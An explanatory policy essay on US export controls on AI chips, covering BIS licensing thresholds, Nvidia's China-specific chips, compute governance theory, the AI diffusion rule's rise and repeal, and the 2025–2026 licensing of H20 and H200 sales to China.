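# US chip export controls as a bipartisan tool of frontier AI governance

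## What are chip export controls, and why can they be used to govern AI?

Export controls are government rules on which goods may go to which foreign buyers. In October 2022, the Biden administration applied them to the specialised chips that companies use to build and run advanced AI, as a national security measure meant chiefly to keep the best of those chips out of China. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's leading AI chips, so the US government can determine how much computing power ("compute") a foreign company gets. President Trump's second administration has tightened some controls but loosened others, despite what *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes as a long-standing consensus in both parties for restricting China's access.

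People worried about the risks of advanced AI became interested in the same rules for a different reason. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of chips working together. A government that can count and withhold chips can use them to control AI development in a way that it can't use data or ideas.

### How the licensing system works

The authority to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. Under the act, the Secretary of Commerce acts for the President in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does the daily work. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and each entry has a code, a technical description and the destinations that require a licence. Many goods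 are not on the list, and others need a licence for only a few countries. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

A seller checks the product against the list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the seller must apply to BIS before shipping. BIS then decides according to a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve; under a presumption of approval, it does the reverse; case-by-case review lies between them. The choice of review policy matters a lot, because officials can use it to change how many chips are exported without changing the list. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that BIS has said even a presumption of denial allows individual approvals.

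Other departments also have a say in BIS's licensing decisions. BIS's procedural rules, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, let Defense, Energy and State review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a second committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting time spent on things like checks on the buyer.

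BIS can also write new rules quickly. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the bureau put its chip rules into effect before the public had finished commenting, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling. It could therefore restrict AI chips without Congress voting on a new AI law. An administration can use the same discretion to relax the rules just as quickly.

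Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced ones, and a chip can go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. US export law can still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule. Under the version for advanced computing in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip is covered if it meets the performance description and passes a test of origin. It passes that test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is such a product. Practically every leading-edge chip plant uses American tools, so almost any chip powerful enough to matter qualifies. The seller must also know that the chip is going to a restricted destination. This requirement is a weakness because it limits the liability of firms that do not know where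 their chips end up.

### Two rules, and the chips Nvidia designed to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the 3A090 entry that October. BIS gave military and human rights reasons, saying that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, to make military decisions and to conduct mass surveillance. A chip fell under the entry only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing power. The data-speed threshold made technical sense because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and a slow link leaves fast chips idle.

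Nvidia's two main AI chips, the A100 and the H100, met both tests. But a chip that failed either test could go to China without a licence, and within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800 there. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called this the first reported effort of its kind. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then modified the H100 to make the H800. The Congressional Research Service puts the H800's link speed at 400 as well, while Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* put it at around 300. Nvidia would not disclose the details. By August 2023 Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 100,000 A800s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia plans three AI chips for China after US restrictions*, and the Chinese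 laboratory DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the old measure of processing power with a clearer definition, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from building an equally powerful computer out of many smaller chips that are each under the TPP limit.

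The 2023 thresholds come in two tiers. The upper tier takes in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Sellers could still ship lower-tier data-centre chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. The entry did not cover chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, if their TPP was under 4,800.

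BIS also extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are lists of countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo, with an exemption for some close partners. China is in D:5. BIS would presume denial for D:5 destinations, Macau, and any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, and would generally presume approval for the other newly covered countries. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement worldwide. The worldwide requirement was still in the regulations in early 2026, but the Trump administration had stopped enforcing it except for the previously covered country groups and buyers headquartered in China.

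### Working out a chip's TPP

The legal text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines the measure as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of these steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so the speed on a manufacturer's data sheet normally includes this doubling already. Bit length is the precision of the numbers. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels out this difference. For example, 600 trillion operations per second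 at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest counts.

Data sheets often advertise a chip's "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The regulation uses the lower "dense" speed, so calculating TPP from the H100's advertised sparse speed would give twice the correct value.

With the dense 8-bit speeds from the chips' published specifications, the sums come out like this:

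| Chip | Operations per second at 8 bits (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H20 was one of three chips that Nvidia planned for China after the 2023 rule, along with the weaker L20 and L2. Its TPP is 32 points below the lower tier's 2,400 line. It has an area of about 814 square millimetres, like the H100 from which it derives, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the tier's other branch starts. The A800 matched the A100's 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,992. It was legal under the 2022 rule because its link was slower than the A100's, but the 2023 rule no longer considered link speed.

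### Why memory matters as well

Measured by TPP, the H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power. That figure badly understates the H20's performance for some work, for the reason shown in the last column of the table.

To write each token, a word or fragment of a word, a chip running a language model must read all the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 moves 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 57 times a second and write at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 has slower memory and manages about 48. This uses little of the H20's arithmetic capacity. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, so 57 tokens a second use about 8 trillion of the 296 trillion operations the chip can perform each second. Operators can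 use more of this capacity by serving many users at once, since the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. Training depends much more on arithmetic, and there the H100 is far ahead. But for inference, the everyday running of a finished model, a chip with low TPP and fast memory can perform very well.

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, when sold separately. The controls exclude memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, so they did not cover a finished H20. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, requiring a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*). The H200 meets both limits, while the B200 exceeds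 both.

### The theory of compute governance

The first full statement of the idea that chips could be used to govern AI in general came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper whose nineteen authors included staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They describe AI systems as made from data, algorithms and compute, combined by skilled people. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them leaves no less for others, whereas a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place at a time. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. Some of these four properties have held up better than others since the paper was published.

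Large clusters of AI chips are easier to detect than small ones. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Frontier clusters have grown since 2024, which if anything makes them easier to find. Single chips, however, are small enough to smuggle, and finding a data centre doesn't reveal who is using it. As early as 2023, BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China.

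Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to hand them over, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. The US made refusal more effective by extending the controls to more countries in 2023 and adding controls on memory in 2024. Remote access makes it less effective, since a company can rent computing power over a network without owning a chip. The controls also depend on the government's willingness to keep refusing sales. In January 2026, the administration chose to consider allowing sales of the H200, though it could still have blocked them.

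Sastry and colleagues were right that computing power is easy to quantify, and anyone with a chip's data sheet can now apply BIS's formula. It is less clear how well the result measures what matters. Regulators began with link speed, moved to processing power and performance density, and then added memory bandwidth, because each test left out something important and Nvidia could design chips to stay within its limits. Sastry and colleagues also list algorithmic progress among the limits of the approach. As methods improve, developers need less compute for the same result, so a fixed threshold allows more capability every year.

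The concentration of the supply chain has held up best. Khawam describes American companies leading chip design, TSMC and other US partners controlling manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies controlling the production of chipmaking machines. Having so few factories gives regulators a natural checkpoint, which BIS began to use with a rule in January 2025. Under that rule, a chip factory must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. It can rebut the presumption if an approved or authorised designer attests to the chip's performance, or if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. But China is building its own industry, and White House AI adviser David Sacks has argued that strict controls help it by handing the Chinese market to Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Sastry and colleagues had named the same danger, "decoupling",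 two years earlier. Decoupling has not gone very far yet. Khawam reports an estimate that the January 2026 rule would allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

The theory also has limits unrelated to China. Small specialised models can be dangerous without much compute, and controlling chips can threaten privacy or concentrate power in whoever controls them. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone and use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

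### Who gets chips, and what they do with them

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways a government can use its control over compute: to see who is developing what (visibility), to influence who can build AI and how fast (allocation), and to make developers obey rules (enforcement). Export controls are mostly a form of allocation, and a coarse one, because they sort buyers by country and headquarters location. They place no conditions on what a US company trains with chips it buys at home, however large or reckless the training run.

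The paper discusses other mechanisms for rules about use: reports from cloud providers on large training runs, an international registry of chips, privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads, hardware limits on how many chips can work together, and arrangements that require several parties to consent to a risky training run. Its authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable, and some of the mechanisms still needed basic research.

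Some export rules do restrict use. The 2022 rule required licences for many items bound for Chinese supercomputers, whatever the item's performance. But US officials can't easily observe how items are used abroad. BIS wrote, in explaining its controls on chipmaking that year, that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which items were meant for forbidden purposes. That is an argument for controlling possession instead, because if officials cannot tell a civilian buyer from a military one, the safe course is to refuse both.

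The January 2026 rule instead allows chips to be exported and tries to control how they are used. Flanagan and colleagues list its conditions. An applicant must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes and that military users will not get remote access. The Chinese recipient must have procedures for checking its customers, and the applicant must identify intended remote users in China and several other countries. A recipient that rents out computing power may not pass model weights to users the licence does not cover. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample of them, before export.

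The laboratory test is the easy part, because it happens in the United States and concerns the chip. Everything else concerns what people do in a Chinese data centre after delivery, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who point out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside the country. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive and enforceable while also protecting national security, so he proposed ending the sales altogether.

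## What did the AI diffusion rule do, and what was lost when it was withdrawn?

Until January 2025, buyers in most of the world could import any number of American AI chips without a licence, unless their parent company was in China or another arms-embargoed country. On 13 January, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to every country and capped the number that most countries could get. It also contained what ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* calls the first export controls on AI models. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so most of its requirements never took effect in practice.

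### Three groups of countries

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted the world into three groups. The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Sellers could ship chips to companies based in these places without a licence if the buyer signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass them on to companies from elsewhere.

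BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. The remaining countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), formed a middle group and faced a cap. This group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Exemptions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was, so an Indian company's data centre in France did not qualify for the French exemption.

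### The caps and the ways around them

The rule capped each middle-group country at 790 million TPP of chips for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap comes to about 49,900 H100s, or about 22,000 of the newer B200s. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. A government could get up to double the cap by giving the United States security assurances.

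Small orders also did not count towards the cap, nor did exports to data-centre operators that BIS had vetted in advance, which the rule calls validated end users.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Country cap with full increase for assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| Vetted national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
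| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

National operators could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Companies from the 19 favoured countries could instead apply for "universal" status, which let them build almost anywhere under one approval. A universal operator had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the favoured countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American universal operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

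BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that chips belonging to vetted operators would not count against a country's allocation. The 790 million figure therefore limited only what unvetted buyers could get through ordinary licences, not all the computing power in a country. This gave anyone planning a large data centre a strong reason to accept the conditions of vetting.

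Suppose a Polish company with no Chinese ties wanted 5,000 H100s. That is about 79 million TPP, too much for the small-order exemption, so the seller would have to apply for a licence and submit a purchase order. BIS would presume approval, and the order would use a tenth of Poland's cap. If other buyers had already used the cap, the company could rent computing power from a universal operator or seek national operator status, which also required an arrangement between the Polish and US governments. A German company buying the same chips would only have to sign the certificate.

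### Security conditions

Vetted operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Physical requirements included windowless core server areas and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Twice a year, they had to give BIS an inventory of their chips at each site. National operators also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers.

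Some conditions protected model weights. Operators had to store the weights of the most advanced models on machines that held no other organisation's data, and limit how much information could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface for tasks such as asking the model questions.

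The rule did not restrict ordinary use of AI. Vetted operators could run finished models for customers and sell access to them, but they needed permission to train a model above the rule's threshold outside the favoured countries, or for a company based outside them.

### The control on model weights

BIS added an entry to its control list, 4E091, for the weights of "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If one buyer held a country's whole cap of 50,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of top speed, it would reach the threshold in about 58 days. The 1,700 H100s that a buyer could get each year through small orders would need almost five years, so the small-order exemption was well below what frontier training required.

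Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for companies from the favoured countries that stored them in a secure facility outside the embargoed countries. An American laboratory could therefore put its model on its own servers in Poland if the site met the security conditions, but if it applied for a licence to give the weights to a Polish company, BIS would presume denial. The rule could also apply to a model trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US export law. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a related warning to cloud companies that if a customer from outside the favoured countries trained a model above the threshold, they should ask whether the customer planned to export it.

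The control had two large exemptions. BIS did not control open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it did not control a closed model less capable than the best open one, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. The second exemption made some sense, because refusing to export a model achieves little if the buyer can download a better one. But each advance in open models, including Chinese ones, would raise the level at which the control began. The rule also expressly allowed developers to publish their weights, so a company that needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil could legally release them for anyone to download.

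### Security aims and competition with China

Biden officials justified the rule by citing both the dangers of AI and the need for American leadership. The preamble, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

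The rules on storing weights, limiting their extraction and vetting staff mainly served security. They would have made it harder for criminals and terrorists, as well as China, to steal weights, so they would have been useful even if China had no AI industry. The chip inventories would have given the government what Sastry and colleagues call visibility, at least over large foreign data centres.

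Other parts of the rule were about China. They included the presumption of denial, the tests for Chinese ownership and influence, and a requirement that vetted operators remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from their supply chains. This requirement had a security purpose, but it also protected American suppliers from Chinese competitors.

The country caps and the limits on where operators could build are harder to classify. They made it more difficult to move large numbers of chips to China through a third country. They also kept most frontier computing power in the United States and a few allied countries, which protected the American lead over every other country, including friendly states in the middle group. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,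 said one aim of the rule was to keep frontier training in those countries.

That announcement lists weapons, cyberattacks and human rights abuses among the risks, but not loss of human control over AI. The rule did not require developers to test models for dangerous behaviour and, like the earlier chip controls, did not restrict training inside the United States. For people worried about loss of control, the benefits were indirect. Advanced weights would be harder to steal, and the government would know more about where the chips were.

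### Objections and replies

Many in the US technology industry warned before publication that the rule would disrupt and harm American companies, according to ArentFox Schiff. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that US partners and allies also protested. European governments had reason to object because the rule split the EU's single market. A company in Germany could buy chips freely but would need American permission to move them to Poland.

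The Trump administration shared the industry's view. The Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would "stymie American innovation", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The department promised a much simpler replacement.

The rule's defenders replied that most trade would continue without much trouble. Allies were exempt, small orders needed no licence, and vetted operators could build on a large scale. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, argued that the rule managed national security risks without stifling innovation. BIS added that a three-year schedule of limits would help companies plan.

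The charge of complexity was fair, because a seller had to work out the buyer's location, headquarters and ultimate parent, then choose among several exceptions, two kinds of operator approval and an ordinary licence subject to a cap. The claim about innovation is weaker, because the rule limited American companies' expansion abroad but not how many chips they could buy for use at home.

Another objection is that countries unable to get enough American chips would buy from Huawei, much as David Sacks has argued about China itself. This was a real long-term risk, but Huawei had little to sell them at first, because the Chinese output that Khawam reports was small and China wanted those chips for itself. The Trump administration also tried to discourage such purchases. On the day BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating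 US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), written ten days into Trump's term, predicted that his officials would share the concerns behind the rule. The prediction proved partly right. In November 2026 the administration began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to five countries that had been in the rule's middle group, because of the risk that the chips would be diverted to China.

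### Twenty-two months on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, or with some of the security conditions until January 2026. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. In one version of the release, BIS wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. The difference matters legally because an agency normally has to publish a new regulation to repeal an old one. BIS had not done this, so the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

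BIS made one attempt to complete the rescission of the diffusion rule in early 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had earlier described this rulemaking as a plan to rescind portions of the diffusion rule and create a more streamlined framework. It withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to the same outlet's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

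Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress vote to overturn them. The Commerce Department argued that the press release was only a first step towards repeal. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, GAO accepted this about the planned repeal but not about the decision to stop enforcing the diffusion rule, because that decision was final, applied to everyone and removed obligations from companies. GAO concluded that the decision to stop enforcing was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

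Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought GAO's decision probably had little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But they said it made exporters more confused about which requirements still applied.

### The gap for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

The most serious confusion was about an older requirement, introduced in November 2023, that sellers get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. Without this requirement, a Chinese firm could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia, which was not then on the list of restricted destinations.

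Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how the diffusion rule disturbed this arrangement. The new rule required a licence for the strongest chips everywhere, so a separate provision for Chinese subsidiaries seemed unnecessary, and BIS removed those chips from the 2023 provision. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, companies could reasonably ask whether selling the strongest chips to Chinese subsidiaries still required a licence. The rules were clearer for weaker chips, which the 2023 provision still covered.

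BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers still needed a licence for the strongest chips if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer itself was elsewhere. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so it still applied despite the decision not to enforce that rule. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also applied to products containing the chips.

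BIS presented the requirement as one that had never lapsed, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes a loophole the administration left open for a year, and notes that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. The guidance did little about chips already delivered, because it let "bona fide operators" of data centres, a term BIS did not define, keep using and servicing them until further notice.

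BIS could have avoided this gap by repealing the diffusion rule in May 2025 and restoring the 2023 wording at the same time. Whether or not the rule should have been withdrawn, announcing the withdrawal by press release created a problem that the rule's critics had not asked for.

### What BIS removed, and what it kept

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in an interim rule published on 19 November 2026. The interim rule is mainly about Chinese companies' remote access to chips, and BIS (2026) discussed that subject in its announcement without mentioning the diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the interim rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including several licence exceptions and the 4E091 entry for model weights. The interim rule restored the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change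 the details.

Two parts of the diffusion rule survived. One is an exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them. Without it, a chip might need several licences as it passed between factories on its way to a customer. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. This is useful because BIS can add a country to the licence requirement without first extending its authority over foreign-made chips.

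Most of what the United States lost when the rule was withdrawn had not yet taken effect. The rule would have given the government regular inventories of chips in large foreign data centres and limited how many chips unvetted buyers could accumulate in any one country. The administration preferred to negotiate large sales with individual governments, notably the Gulf states. That approach lets officials set conditions to suit each country, but buyers elsewhere have no common standard to meet.

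The end of the weights control matters most for safety. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule lists no replacement for 4E091, which would have imposed a legal duty to protect advanced weights stored abroad. The government can still act against particular models. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 it restricted Anthropic's newest Claude models for several weeks over cybersecurity concerns. Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes the restrictions as export controls. But a developer has a much better chance to prepare for a published threshold with known security conditions than for a ban that officials impose after they become alarmed about a model.

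## How did the United States come to license AI chip sales to China?

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to be legal to sell there. By December, President Trump had agreed to let China buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. BIS then approved the sale of almost 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers in about six months. Most seem not to have reached mainland China by late 2026, mainly because the Chinese government held up imports.

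### The H20 ban and its reversal

The 2023 limits did not account for the H20's fast memory, so in April the administration restricted chips by data speed instead. It told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with comparable memory bandwidth or link speed. Using a letter without first publishing a new rule made the restriction quick to impose and easy to undo.

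The administration reversed itself in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay on the politics of the decision, attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. This was a new public position for the industry. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March, no major technology company had suggested giving China access to leading American hardware. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

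In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, would pay the same share on a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for a better chip than the H20. Khawam's explanation is more convincing, because Beijing also restricted the H200 without a similar insult beforehand.

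### Export controls in the trade talks

American officials had long held that national security controls were not negotiable. The clearest break with that position concerned a rule about company ownership. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Previously, sellers could usually treat an unlisted subsidiary like any other Chinese buyer, even if a listed Chinese company owned 60 percent of it. The affiliates rule, in force from 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to foreign affiliates at least half owned by listed companies.

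On 9 October China announced new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. In return, China suspended its October controls and promised general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that the BIS suspension would end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension", so Washington could keep using the rule as leverage.

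The exchange was valuable to the United States, which depends heavily on Chinese minerals. But it also gave China a reason to impose new controls whenever it wants an American one removed, and to keep asking for more. Khawam describes this happening with chips. After the administration banned H20 sales and then allowed them again, he writes, Beijing took the reversal as an opening to hold out for more powerful chips.

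On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump announced that "approved customers" in China could buy the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X. The United States would receive 25 percent of the sales. Unlike the deal over the affiliates rule, the announced terms included no Chinese concession.

### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers still needed a licence for every sale, but BIS would no longer presume denial if the applicant met a list of conditions and the chip was below the rule's ceilings on processing power and memory bandwidth, as the H200 was.

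One condition caps the total processing power of a given chip shipped to China and Macau at half the total shipped to customers in the United States. Flanagan and colleagues explain that the US total is counted from the exporter's first commercial shipment of the chip for use in the country. A company that had sold 1.8 million H200s in the United States since launch could therefore send up to 900,000 to China, even if American customers were now mostly buying newer models.

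The same condition makes it harder for Nvidia to design another chip just for China, as it did with the H20. The limit is half of a chip's American sales, so it would be zero for a chip designed only for China. The rule also requires that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This is a better way to deal with chips built to fit the thresholds than redrawing the thresholds, as BIS did in 2023.

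Applicants must also certify that exports to China will not delay existing or new US orders for their advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or use factory capacity that would otherwise go to making equally or more advanced chips for American users. BIS can check compliance with the volume limit against sales records, but the promise about factory capacity is much harder to test. It depends on what TSMC would have made without the Chinese orders, and the companies that want to sell know most about that.

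The remaining conditions, such as screening customers and remote users, mostly concern the buyer. The applicant must also describe the physical security at the Chinese site. The laboratory that tests the chips before export must be in the United States and have its headquarters there, a requirement that is how the government gets paid.

### How the 25 percent is collected

The easier review policy covers the H200 only when it is exported from the United States. Nvidia could ship the chip straight from Taiwan to China, but BIS still presumes denial for shipments from anywhere outside the United States. A seller who wants the easier review must therefore bring the chips into the United States, have them tested, and send them out again.

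The day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation putting a 25 percent tariff on imports of these chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says it applies to chips "not intended for use in the United States". The full tariff is therefore due on a chip that enters the country only for testing on its way to China, but not on an H200 imported by an American data centre.

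Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they later re-export, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation does not allow drawback on this tariff (EY, 2026). Without that exclusion, the tariff would have raised very little, because the chips are always re-exported. If Nvidia declared its full selling price at the border, $100 million of H200s would bring the Treasury $25 million.

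### Is it legal to charge for an export licence?

The 15 percent arrangement for the H20 was open to two strong legal objections. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo because it did not reflect how much exporters used the harbours. A 15 percent share of revenue is even less related to what it costs BIS to process an application.

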